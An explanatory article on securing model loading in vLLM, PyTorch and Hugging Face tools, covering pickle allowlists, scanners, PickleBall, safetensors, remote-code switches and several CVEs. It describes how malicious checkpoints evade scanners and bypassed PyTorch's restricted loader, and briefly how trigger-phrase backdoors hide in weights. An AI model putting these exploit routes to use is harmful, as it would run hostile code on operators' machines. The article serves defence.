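# Restricting What Model-Serving and Training Processes May Load

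## What a model process loads and how loading can run code

Loading restrictions are security controls over the files that a machine-learning program reads while it starts and runs. Besides a trained model, the program needs a Python interpreter, software packages, compiled libraries for the graphics processors (GPUs), settings, and sometimes extra Python files from the model's publisher. Several of these can contain code that runs during loading, with all of the loading program's permissions. The controls keep unwanted code from running, or limit the damage if it does run. Most of the techniques are old ones from operating systems and software security. They matter for machine learning because its practitioners routinely load files from strangers. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest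 public site for sharing models.

### What serving and training processes hold

A serving process is a running program that keeps a trained model in memory and uses it to answer requests. A training process runs data through a model, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and saves its progress to disk as it goes.

Serving and training processes are both worth attacking for their model weights and GPU time, and they usually hold credentials as well. vLLM is a popular open-source server for language models. Its *Security* guide lists Hugging Face tokens, cloud storage keys and internal service tokens among the secrets that the server's environment variables may contain. When vLLM runs on several machines through Ray, a framework for distributed computing, it copies nearly all of these variables to the GPU workers by default, so a key meant for one machine ends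 up on all of them.

The process also has privileged access to the internal network. Machines that share a large model exchange data through PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that these distributed features accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checks. Anybody who can reach the network can therefore run code as the user who started PyTorch. The usual remedy is to isolate the network, but hostile code that arrives in a model file runs inside it.

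### A server starts

When an operator starts a vLLM server, Python reads startup files in its package directories before any of the server's own code runs. According to the documentation of Python's *site* module, a file ending in .pth can add directories to Python's package search path, and any line in it that begins with "import" runs as code. Python 3.15 introduced a replacement, files ending in .start, which name functions for Python to call. Python then tries to import a module named sitecustomize. Unless the operator passes the option -S, Python does all of this at every start, whether or not the server uses the package that installed the file.

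Importing a Python package runs its top-level code. vLLM also loads every general plugin it finds among the installed packages unless the operator narrows the set. Many packages include shared libraries, which are files of compiled code (.so on Linux). The dynamic linker, an operating-system component, finds these libraries by following a search order and loads them into the process. It also runs any initialisation routines they contain. Operators seldom choose these files by name. For instance, vLLM's maintainers point out that some packages include their own copy of the OpenSSL cryptography library.

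The server next downloads the model, the first thing it loads from the model's publisher. It uses Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Unless the operator specifies a commit, the library fetches the "main" branch, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, can therefore change what the next download contains.

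A model process first needs the configuration, which, as Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains, contains the information necessary to build the model, such as its type and the size of its layers. If the Transformers library has no built-in class for that type of model, the repository has to supply one as Python files. Such files are usually called remote code, meaning Python files that come with a model or dataset repository and run on the machine that loads it. Transformers requires consent to run them, normally through a setting named `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. Across the five hubs in the study, 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could execute while a model loads, and the rest were auxiliary scripts and leftovers.

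Then the server reads the checkpoint, the file that holds the model's saved weights and sometimes other saved objects. Rebuilding objects in memory from a saved file is called deserialization, and its risk depends on the format. A file in pickle, Python's built-in saving format, is a small program that rebuilds objects when run. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a block of descriptive text. Transformers loads the safetensors version when a repository has one, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, but pickle files are still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files.

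The tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, comes with a chat template. The template is a short program in the Jinja template language that combines the messages of a conversation into the single text the model reads, and the server runs it on incoming chats. Finally, vLLM speeds up the model with just-in-time compilation, which produces machine code in memory while the program runs, and caches the results on disk. vLLM loads cached files without checking their integrity, and loading some of the cache formats can execute code, so anyone who can write to the cache directory can run code in the server.

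A training process goes through most of the same steps and also loads datasets and resumed checkpoints. Some dataset repositories contain loading scripts, which are also remote code. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exploited dataset processing. A resumed checkpoint holds whatever an interrupted run needs to continue, including the state of its random-number generators. According to *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) in OSV, a public vulnerability database, the training class in Transformers loaded the file containing that state without PyTorch's restricted mode, so a crafted file could run code on installations with PyTorch older than 2.6.

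The table lists the items in rough loading order, with the two that only training adds at the end.

| Item | Who controls it | Can it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Python startup files | Anyone who can write to the package directories, including every installed package | Yes, at each start of Python |
| Python packages and plugins | Package authors; the operator picks names and versions | Yes, on import |
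| Shared libraries | Package authors, hardware vendors, builders of the system image | Yes, when the dynamic linker loads them |
| Model configuration | Model publisher | Only if the loader turns names in it into functions or fetches code that it points to |
| Bundled Python files (remote code) | Model publisher | Yes, once the operator consents |
| Checkpoint | Model publisher | Pickle: yes, unless the loader restricts it. Safetensors: no, by design |
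| Chat template | Model publisher | It is a program; it reaches Python functions only if the renderer fails to confine it |
| Compile cache | Anyone who can write to the cache directory | Yes, in some formats |
| Dataset | Dataset publisher | Loading scripts: yes. Plain records: only through the loader's handling of them |
| Resumed checkpoint | Anyone who can write to the run's storage | Yes, if it contains pickle files and the loader does not restrict them |

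### The argument that a model is data

The case for loading models without precautions is that a model is data, and data does nothing by itself. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The files in a model repository hold only numbers and settings.
2. Reading numbers and settings only places values in memory.
3. The loading software works as its developers describe.
4. Nothing else that the process loads can run unwanted code.

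Each of the four is true of only some items in the table. Starting the server would be safe if all four were true of every item.

Model repositories can hold programs as well as numbers and settings. Remote code is one example, and models in the native format of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, are another. TensorFlow's developers describe their models as programs that the framework executes, and treat using an untrusted one as equivalent to running untrusted code. Such programs are hard to eliminate, because weights are useless without a description of the calculation they belong to, and the library does not yet have one for a new architecture. PyTorch's developers recommend distributing weights and code separately, which makes the weights file safer but leaves the operator with a Python file to vet. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di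 Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that weights-only formats in general shift the problem to wherever the code for the architecture comes from.

Reading a pickle file can run code by design, and reading some model files in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, can do so too. Digregorio and colleagues studied Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, a tool for saving models from the scikit-learn library. Both describe models in JSON and advertised this as a safer way to share them, but the researchers found six vulnerabilities across the two projects, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. In Keras, a configuration could name any Python function as a layer of the network, and the loader would import and call it. In Skops, the loader validated one field of the file and acted on another. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, also saves to JSON, but its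 models all have the same fixed structure, so its files don't name functions. The risk therefore depends less on the file format than on how much the loader will build from the file's instructions. The safetensors loader builds very little, and reading a safetensors file only places values in memory. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits.

Bugs in loading software can make loading unsafe even when the files are harmless in principle. In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, the check for remote code ran on the configuration from one network request, but the actual loading used a later request. Mascellino reports that researchers at Zafran Security measured a window of about 0.3 seconds in which a publisher could swap the file. This is a check-to-use gap, a difference in time or code path between checking something and loading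 it that can let unchecked content through. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that Transformers versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 saved a repository's Python files locally before asking the operator for consent. Patches can fix bugs like these, and Diffusers 0.38.0 closed the gap that Zafran found. Pickle's ability to run code during loading is a feature, however, and no patch can remove it without breaking files that depend on it.

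Startup files, packages, shared libraries and compile caches can also run code when a process loads them, whichever model the operator picks. Loading only safetensors files does not prevent this.

The belief that some loading modes are safe affects how people feel about loading models, and may affect how they behave. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners pairs of short loading scripts that differed only in a security setting. With Keras's "safe mode" on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, but the shift is large. The researchers had themselves found ways around safe mode, and when they reported one of the flaws, Google's security team replied that "models are code".

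That slogan goes too far in the other direction. A safetensors checkpoint for an architecture already in the library doesn't include code from its publisher, so a malicious publisher would have to work through the settings, the template or bugs in the loader. Malicious uploads also seem to be rare. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier scan of more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset loading scripts, though such scans mainly find attack patterns their makers already know.

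### Lists, sandboxes and the places where a control can act

An allowlist permits only the items on it, while a denylist permits everything except the items on it. When these lists are used to control model loading, the entries are often callables, meaning Python functions or classes that a program can invoke. Kellas and colleagues divide defences against malicious pickle files into scanners, which search files for callables on a denylist, and restricted loaders, which accept only callables on an allowlist. A gap in an allowlist stops a legitimate model from loading, which users report, but a gap in a denylist lets an attack through, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

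vLLM happens to use both. Plugins that add network endpoints to the server load only if the operator names them, which is an allowlist. The copying of environment variables to Ray workers follows a denylist, so a newly added secret travels to every worker until somebody remembers to list it.

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach, such as a container or a virtual machine. The developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow both advise running untrusted models in one.

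A pickled checkpoint can contain an instruction to start a command shell. Controls can act in the loading function, in the Python interpreter, in the operating-system kernel, or around the whole process.

The loading function can block a callable because it reads the callable's name before invoking it. PyTorch's restricted mode works this way. This check protects only the loads that go through it. For example, Keras's safe mode had no effect on files in the library's older format until version 3.11.3, because the code never passed the setting to the routine that read them.

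Python imports pass through the interpreter whichever file triggers them, so controls there have wider coverage. An operator can disable startup files or install a hook that rejects modules outside an approved set. However, compiled code can act without the interpreter, so a malicious shared library can bypass these controls.

The kernel sits below both Python and compiled code and handles requests from either to open a file, start a program or make memory executable. It can refuse to start the shell, but it does not distinguish trustworthy Python files from untrustworthy ones, because a script is just another file that the interpreter reads.

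If the whole process runs in a sandbox, a malicious model can still start a shell, but the shell has little to use beyond what the operator has left inside. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes a Transformers flaw that let a model run code with trust_remote_code switched off, which could expose cloud credentials. A container would not have protected those credentials from the attacker if it held them and had open internet access.

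### Backdoors in the weights

These controls all address code execution. They don't protect against hidden behaviour that a model learned in training, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes such learned backdoors from the roughly 100 harmful models that the security company JFrog reported on Hugging Face, which contained ordinary malware inside model files. A learned backdoor consists only of numbers, so it fits in a safetensors file, and it passes every allowlist of callables because it calls nothing.

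A sandbox only partly protects against an untrusted model. PyTorch's developers advise against giving such a model sensitive data even inside a sandbox, because the model could leak the data through its answers. A model's behavior can also lead to code execution when a server runs code that the model writes. For example, vLLM can connect a model to a demonstration code interpreter, which runs the model's programs in a container that is not isolated from the network by default. A backdoored model could use that tool to run commands that no loading control had inspected.

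## Allowlists for checkpoint files

A loading function that checks a pickle file's instructions needs a rule for which ones to accept. The rule is hard to write because harmless files use the same instructions as malicious ones.

### The pickle machine

Python's pickle module contains a small interpreter, the pickle machine, and a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for it. The machine keeps its working values on a stack. Most instructions put a plain value there, such as a number, a string or an empty list, or combine values already on the stack. When the machine reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top value on the stack as the loaded object.

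A few instructions can do more than that. Kellas and colleagues sort them by what they do with callables:

- GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a callable. They take its name, import the module that contains it and put the callable on the stack.
- NEWOBJ creates an instance of a class.
- REDUCE invokes a callable. It takes the callable and its arguments from the stack, makes the call and puts the result back.
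- BUILD changes an object, for example by setting its attributes. If the object's class has its own method for restoring saved state, the machine calls that method.

Ordinary files need these instructions too. A Python class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and some arguments. When Python saves an object of that class, it writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, and on loading, the pickle machine calls the function to rebuild the object. PyTorch saves tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights, this way, so a loader that rejected every file containing a call would reject nearly all PyTorch checkpoints.

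Suppose somebody saves a dictionary with one entry, a table of weights with two rows and three columns, under the name "weight". As PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains, the checkpoint is a ZIP archive that keeps the raw numbers in separate files. The pickle file inside the archive only describes how to assemble the table:

1. Put an empty dictionary on the stack, and then the string "weight".
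2. Import PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor.
3. Put the function's arguments on the stack. These include a reference to the raw numbers, the shape (two by three) and an empty ordered dictionary for optional extras. Preparing them takes two more imports, one for the type of the stored numbers and one for the ordered dictionary, and a call that creates the ordered dictionary.
4. Invoke the rebuilding function, which leaves the finished tensor on the stack.
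5. Store the tensor in the dictionary under "weight", and stop.

The file imports three callables and invokes two of them. Kellas and colleagues found the same counts in the models for six of the 16 libraries they studied.

A malicious file can contain the same five steps, preceded by a few instructions that import Python's function for running shell commands and call it. The ordinary pickle machine executes both files in full. A restricted loader accepts the harmless file because its three callables are on the allowlist. When it reaches the malicious file's first import, it finds that the shell function's full name is not on the list and raises an error before anything runs.

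### PyTorch's weights_only loader

PyTorch has its own unpickler that enforces an allowlist. `torch.load` uses it when `weights_only` is on, which has been the default since version 2.6. The 2022 change that introduced the setting, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, allowed little beyond Python's basic types, ordered dictionaries, and PyTorch's own tensor and storage classes.

The list has since grown. In version 2.6, according to Debian's copy of *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the loader also permits sets, counters, complex numbers, and about a dozen functions that rebuild different kinds of tensor. A comment in the code explains that the developers permit a PyTorch function that rebuilds tensors from arrays made with NumPy, the standard Python package for arrays, but not NumPy's own functions, because they don't control those.

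The loader never imports anything for a file. It looks up each name in a table of callables already in memory, so a file cannot run even the top-level code of an unlisted module. The loader checks again whenever the file creates an object, invokes a callable or sets attributes, because a callable could also get onto the stack without an import, for instance as the return value of a permitted call. The loader supports fewer instructions than the ordinary pickle machine and stops with an error at any unsupported instruction.

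Users can extend the list with `add_safe_globals`, which adds callables for the rest of the process, or `safe_globals`, which adds them only for one block of code. When a load fails because a callable is not on the list, the error message includes the callable's name and the function that would permit it. PyTorch can also list a checkpoint's unlisted callables without loading the file, but this misses types created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's data types. Callables from four modules, including Python's `os` module, which has a function for running shell commands, stay blocked even if the user adds them.

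According to PyTorch's documentation, a checkpoint file can call any function a user has added to the allowlist, and it can create instances of any added class and set their state. The file supplies the arguments and the state, so adding a function means trusting it with any input an attacker might choose. A developer may add a class because one checkpoint failed to load, but `add_safe_globals` then permits that class in every later load in the same process.

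Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, has a function that adds the library's own classes to PyTorch's allowlist, as described in NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*. For one kind of saved state, the library has a separate, narrower loader that accepts only plain containers, numbers and basic tensor types. Its replacement for a PyTorch function that loads saved objects from raw bytes keeps `weights_only` on. This matters because a permitted function that started a second, unrestricted load would undo the restriction on the first.

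Extending the allowlist is impractical for some files, such as old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights. PyTorch recommends turning `weights_only` off for these. The error message lists the same option, with a warning that it can result in arbitrary code execution.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the default list is too short. They took the 1,500 most downloaded of 4,553 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. They listed the callables in each file with fickling, a tool that traces a pickle file without running it, and compared them with the default list. Downloading or tracing failed for 74 repositories. Among the other 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that `weights_only` would reject. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

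Only 36 callables caused all these rejections, many of them from large libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A modestly longer list would therefore admit many of the files, if its maintainers could vouch for each addition. Some libraries have turned the restriction off instead. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, did so in its loading function because its models need unlisted callables, so anyone who loads a flair model in the documented way loads it with unrestricted pickle.

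### Why scanners miss malicious files

Users who cannot rely on a restricted loader can fall back on scanners, which look for dangerous callables on a denylist. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site scans its pickle files and displays the imports in each one. Users must then judge whether those imports are safe. The scanner marked some imports as suspicious in one flair model with more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's operations by hand and read flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, and few users will do that for every model.

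Python has too many callables for anyone to list all the dangerous ones. Researchers demonstrated this with two test files that got past ModelScan, Protect AI's scanner. The first wrote to a file through a part of Python's standard library missing from ModelScan's denylist. The second called a forbidden function through a permitted PyTorch module that holds a reference to it. ModelScan accepted the module without checking further. An allowlist blocks both files because the loader rejects any full name that is not on the list, whether the function is new or reached through an unfamiliar route.

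A scanner also has to read the file the same way as the loader. 8kSec, a security training company, describes the nullifAI case of early 2025, in which the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle data was compressed in 7z, an unusual format. Scanners that inspected only standard formats missed them, and the malicious code still ran when the models were loaded. This is a check-to-use gap between two programs that interpret the same file differently. A restricted loader has no such gap within the file it reads, because the code that checks each instruction also carries it out.

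Some scanners, such as the academic tool ModelTracer, load a model and record its requests to the operating system's kernel. ModelTracer raises an alarm if the model starts a program, opens or connects a network socket, or changes file permissions. Disguised names don't evade this check, but ModelTracer ignores file reads and writes, so it misses malicious models that only read or write files. It also raises the alarm only after the harmful call has run, so it should run in a sandbox.

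### PickleBall: one allowlist per library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to load more models while keeping the strictness of an allowlist. Their idea is that a harmless model needs only the callables that rebuild its own parts, and that most of these can be found in the source code of the model's library. A flair model needs flair's classes, for example, while an image-recognition model needs those of its own library. PickleBall therefore derives a separate allowlist for each model class and enforces it with a modified pickle machine.

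The analysis starts with a queue that contains only the model's class, and processes one class at a time:

1. If the class defines a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to two sets, the allowed imports and the allowed invocations. It puts the types of the function's arguments, and of any saved state, in the queue.
2. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the allowed imports only. It puts the subclasses and the types of all attributes in the queue.
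3. The analysis ends when the queue is empty. Each class enters the queue only once, so this always happens.

For example, suppose a library has a class `Model` whose only attribute is a tensor, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. The resulting policy lets a checkpoint import `Model` and the reading function, but invoke only the reading function. Publishers rarely share the program that trained and saved a model, and the analysis does not need it.

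PickleBall separates the import set from the invocation set because its analysis is imprecise. Python variables have no fixed types, so PickleBall often has to allow for more types than a model contains. For sentence-transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, the models in the study imported five callables, but the policy allowed 1,087. Across the 16 libraries, the import sets had between 767 and 1,816 entries, while the invocation sets had only 61 to 64. If a callable appears only in the import set, a file can refer to it, or create an instance of it if it is a class, but cannot call it as a function. The loader also prevents files from changing a callable's recorded name, because an attacker could otherwise pass off an importable callable as an invocable one.

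The analysis can also miss callables that a harmless model needs, especially when a program attached extra data to the model after creating it. PickleBall handles this with lazy enforcement. When a file imports an unlisted callable, the loader puts a stub on the stack and continues. The stub records the callable's name and raises a security error if anything later invokes or accesses it. Twelve flair models contained unlisted training metadata but loaded anyway, because running the model doesn't require it. Stubs also stop an attacker who replaces one of the model's methods with a harmful function and waits for the user to call it.

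### How PickleBall compared

The test set contained 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier research with scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the other two were files the researchers had made to evade scanners. The researchers tried to load every malicious model under each library's policy. They also loaded each benign model and ran a task with it, counting a success only if the output matched the output after an unrestricted load.

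| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, inspects the file | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, runs the file | 44 | 252 |
| `weights_only` | One fixed allowlist | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | One allowlist per model class | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

Both allowlists blocked every malicious model. ModelScan missed nine. Five used callables absent from its denylist, and three fetched more harmful content while running. The ninth had its payload after an early stop instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading. The ordinary pickle machine would also have stopped there, so that payload needed another malicious file to trigger it. ModelTracer missed 40, nearly half, even though part of the collection came from its own developers' research.

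The allowlists' perfect scores show that they resist the attacks people have uploaded so far. All 84 files called functions that a model doesn't need, and none was built to get past an allowlist.

On benign models, PickleBall outperformed `weights_only` in only four libraries: flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. The fixed list in `weights_only` rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46. The researchers had to edit the source code of all four libraries by hand before their analysis could process them, changing no more than about 100 lines in each. In the other 12 libraries, `weights_only` loaded every model, while PickleBall failed on two because they loaded another pickle file while running. The `weights_only` test covered only loading, so it could not have revealed failures that occur when a model runs.

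The 62.3% for `weights_only` is much lower than the roughly 85% of surveyed repositories that had no problem with the default list. For the test, the researchers chose libraries that add custom parts to standard model classes, and 95 of the 252 models came from the four difficult libraries. The survey is therefore a better guide to how often ordinary users will meet a rejection, while the test is better for comparing the tools on hard cases.

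Of PickleBall's 51 rejections, 44 were YOLO models whose files referred to callables by inconsistent names, sometimes without the library's own prefix, so the names did not match the policy. Exact name matching makes an allowlist strict, but it also makes the allowlist fail when names vary, as they did here. Four of the remaining failures came from training metadata that the program turned out to use, and one came from a class that the library kept only to support old models.

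PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to derive a policy, which needs renewing only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added 2.6% to loading time on average, with a median increase of 0.42 milliseconds. The baseline was the version of the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster one written in C, so the real slowdown is larger than 2.6%. The slowdown is unlikely to matter much for large models because their files consist almost entirely of raw numbers.

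### What permitted callables can still do

An allowlist controls which callables a file can reach, but not how the file combines them or what arguments it passes. The researchers compare the remaining danger to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who cannot add new code to a program strings together functions it already contains. They think an attacker might assemble a harmful sequence from the roughly 60 functions that a PickleBall policy allows. They knew of no such attack and called for research into whether one is possible.

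Existing research on such attacks is somewhat reassuring. The automated methods in *Pain Pickle*, a 2022 study of hand-written restricted loaders cited by Kellas and colleagues, mostly exploited loaders that let files look up attributes of permitted objects and so reach unlisted functions through listed ones. PickleBall and `weights_only` don't allow such lookups, and against loaders like these the methods leave an attacker to read the allowlist by hand. A newer tool, PickleCloak, finds useful callables automatically, but it targets scanners' denylists. Still, the length of an allowlist matters as well as its contents, because 60 entries are much easier to review than 600.

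### A format that bypassed the allowlist

CVE-2025-32434, made public in April 2025, is a flaw in PyTorch's `weights_only` setting that let a model file run arbitrary code even with the restriction on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as affected. The original report, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, points out that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so the flaw exposed users who had taken the recommended precaution.

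The fix shows that the flaw was in how `torch.load` handled one of its several file formats, an old one based on tar archives, and not in the allowlist itself. Fedora's *CVE 2025 32434 ported.patch* (2025), which adapts the fix to PyTorch 2.5.1, makes the loader refuse these files when `weights_only` is on. In a comment on the bug report that Hanwate (2025) opened as *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, Alexander Lent explained that old tar files can only be loaded unsafely, and that PyTorch went on loading them even when the user had asked for the restriction. The patch also changes one of PyTorch's own tests, which had expected an old tar file to load with the restriction on.

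The discoverers, Zhou and Song (2025), describe a different route in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*. They report that even with `weights_only` on, `torch.load` also accepted files in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that saves a model's program along with its weights. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301*, TorchScript archives contain Python source files as well as pickle files. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in the engine that runs these programs and used them to execute code of their choice. PyTorch's developers blocked that route in a separate change.

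Either route let the harmful content bypass the allowlist. A restriction in a loading function works only if every branch of the function applies it, and old formats are easy to overlook because hardly anyone uses them. Refusing the old format was a simple fix that inconveniences only people who still have such files.

The Comparitech newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes an attack presented at Black Hat Asia in 2026, in which a TorchScript file reached a memory-safety flaw despite `weights_only=True`. The researchers demonstrated it on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search engine. The newsletter does not give the PyTorch version, so the attack may have depended on a route that newer versions block.

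Other loading functions can omit the allowlist, as the training class in Transformers did until recently. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center, reported that PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework for training models, called `torch.load` on checkpoints without enforcing the restriction. In March 2026, *Submit #774681* (ez-lbz, 2026) reported a similar problem in PyTorch 2.10 itself. `torch.export.load`, which reads a newer format for exported models, had no setting to enforce restricted loading. It could fall back to unrestricted pickle if an error occurred during normal loading. It could also do so if the file's configuration called for pickle, which let the file's author decide whether the restriction applied.

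Operators can close part of this gap without changing code by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every call to `torch.load` use the restricted loader, even where a library has turned it off. The setting does not affect code that calls Python's pickle module directly. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security problems, flags unsafe calls to `torch.load` under rule B614.

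A user on PyTorch's developer forum asked how to fix CVE-2025-32434 in an old version. The reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* was that the flaw only matters to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do in general. This advice is sound, but it doesn't address the user's concern, because a restricted loader is mainly for people who may load untrusted files.

### A memory flaw inside the restricted loader

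Ji'an Zhou, who co-discovered the first flaw, found another in the restricted loader. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (January 2026) describes checkpoints that corrupt the process's memory when loaded with `weights_only` on, which could lead to arbitrary code execution. The advisory lists two missing checks.

The loader did not check that an object was a dictionary before carrying out SETITEM and SETITEMS, the instructions that store dictionary entries. In the version 2.6 source code that Debian reproduces, the loader verifies that an object is a list before appending to it, but has no equivalent test before storing dictionary entries. The loader also did not check that the number of elements a file declared for its raw numeric data matched the number in the archive.

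A malicious file could exploit missing type and size checks using only permitted callables. In PyTorch, storing an entry in a tensor runs compiled code that writes directly to memory. If a size is wrong, this code may read or write beyond the tensor's memory. An allowlist of names does not stop this attack, because every name in the file is on the list. The loader also has to check types and sizes before it passes values to compiled code.

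PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 as vulnerable. That version belongs to the first release line with the restricted loader, so the flaw probably went unnoticed for about three years. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers had already added a warning to the documentation that memory corruption might still be possible with `weights_only` on, and that the setting does not protect against denial of service, meaning files that crash or stall the process. They also warned that even a file that loads without errors can produce objects that cause harm later. Their example is a tensor of positions and values that the user's own code turns into a sparse tensor, which stores only its non-zero entries. If the positions lie outside the tensor, later code could read or write the wrong memory.

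A missed format can be handled by reducing the number of loading paths or by adding a control that also covers the paths nobody thought of. Memory errors require stricter checks of values inside the loader, and a sandbox in case those checks fail.

### Safetensors

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, needs no allowlist because it has no instructions for importing objects, calling them or setting their attributes. An attacker therefore has no callables to combine. A safetensors file contains a description of each tensor, with its name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the raw numbers. The code that reads the description could still have a bug, but it is much smaller than a pickle machine and therefore easier to audit.

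This format is less flexible than pickle, which can save nearly any Python object, including whole models and the settings of a training run. Kellas and colleagues therefore expect the two formats to coexist, along with GGUF, which is designed for running language models efficiently.

Their survey, which runs to March 2025, found that many developers of large language models had already switched to safetensors. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in that format. Pickle remained common elsewhere. Repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle files had more than 400 million. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 existed only as pickle. Repositories with only safetensors or GGUF files had few downloads by comparison.

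These figures are 21 months old, and the shares may have changed considerably by late 2026. They also count repository downloads, not file loads. Because Transformers prefers safetensors files, many of the 1.7 billion downloads probably never led to a pickle load.

Pickle files often remain in a repository after its publisher adds a safetensors version. Llama 3.1, for example, came with a pickle copy as a backup. Publishers who adapt a safetensors model to a new purpose may also add pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file with the settings for the additional training. A model first released in a safe format can therefore include a pickle file by the time it reaches the operator.

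To get the protection of safetensors, an operator must make sure that the process opens no pickle file from the repository, whether as a fallback for missing weights or to read training settings. Even then, the process receives the repository's Python files, configuration and chat template without using the safetensors loader.

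## Switches for Python code shipped with a model

A publisher with a new model architecture can wait for the maintainers of Transformers to add it, or write a Python class for it and upload the class with the weights. Moonshot AI uploaded its own class with Kimi K2.5. The loading instructions on the model's Hugging Face page and the server command in vLLM's recipe, *Kimi K2.5*, both turn on `trust_remote_code`.

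vLLM has its own fast implementations of many architectures. When it lacks one, vLLM falls back on the version in Transformers, and with the operator's consent it can run a class from the model's own repository. An operator who refuses remote code may therefore have to wait for a new model until one of the two libraries supports it.

### From a configuration entry to running code

In Transformers, running a repository's code starts with the configuration file, `config.json`. If the repository has its own classes, this file contains an `auto_map` entry, which pairs each role, such as the model or the class that holds its settings, with a class. Each class reference consists of a Python file's name and a class name. If the reference begins with another repository's name and two hyphens, the Python file comes from that repository.

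Loading such a model takes four steps:

1. The library downloads `config.json` and finds the `auto_map` entry.
2. It checks `trust_remote_code`. If the setting is off, the library uses its own class for that type of model, or stops with an error if it has none.
3. A function called `get_class_from_dynamic_module` downloads the Python file and imports it.
4. The library creates an instance of the class and fills it with the weights.

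Importing a Python file runs its top-level code, so a hostile file can do damage in step 3, before the library has created anything from it. A refusal helps only if it takes effect before the import. The import function in step 3 imports whatever file its caller names without checking for consent, so any code that calls it has to do the check in step 2 first.

### What the switch decides

`trust_remote_code` controls whether Python files shipped with a model may run on the machine that loads it. It is off by default. In Transformers it applies to one loading call, and in vLLM it applies to the whole server.

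An allowlist of repositories at pinned revisions would be a narrower control. Each entry would contain a repository's name and a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of its files, and the loader would run code only if both matched.

A publisher can change a model's custom code after a user has reviewed it. When Diffusers refuses to load a model with custom code, its error message links to the Python file so that the user can read it first. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces an example in which the link leads to the repository's "main" branch. A user who reads the file there and turns the switch on has approved whatever the branch contains at the next download, which may differ from what they read. Hugging Face therefore recommends loading custom models from a specific commit. The `revision` setting also accepts branch and tag names, but a publisher can move those to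 new files, so only a commit hash keeps the code from changing.

Even a single load can mix versions of a model's files. Transformers records the commit of the configuration file it reads and uses the same commit for most later downloads. Zaban and Shani found that some code paths did not pass the commit to the function that fetches the Python file, so it fetched the newest version. The publisher of a trusted model, or somebody who had taken over the account, could therefore briefly upload hostile code that would run for some of the people loading the model at that moment. Transformers prints a warning when it downloads a new version of a code file but still runs the file. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

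Pinning a model to a commit may not pin its code. If `auto_map` points to a second repository, the first repository's commit hash has no meaning there, and the user needs to set a separate option, `code_revision`.

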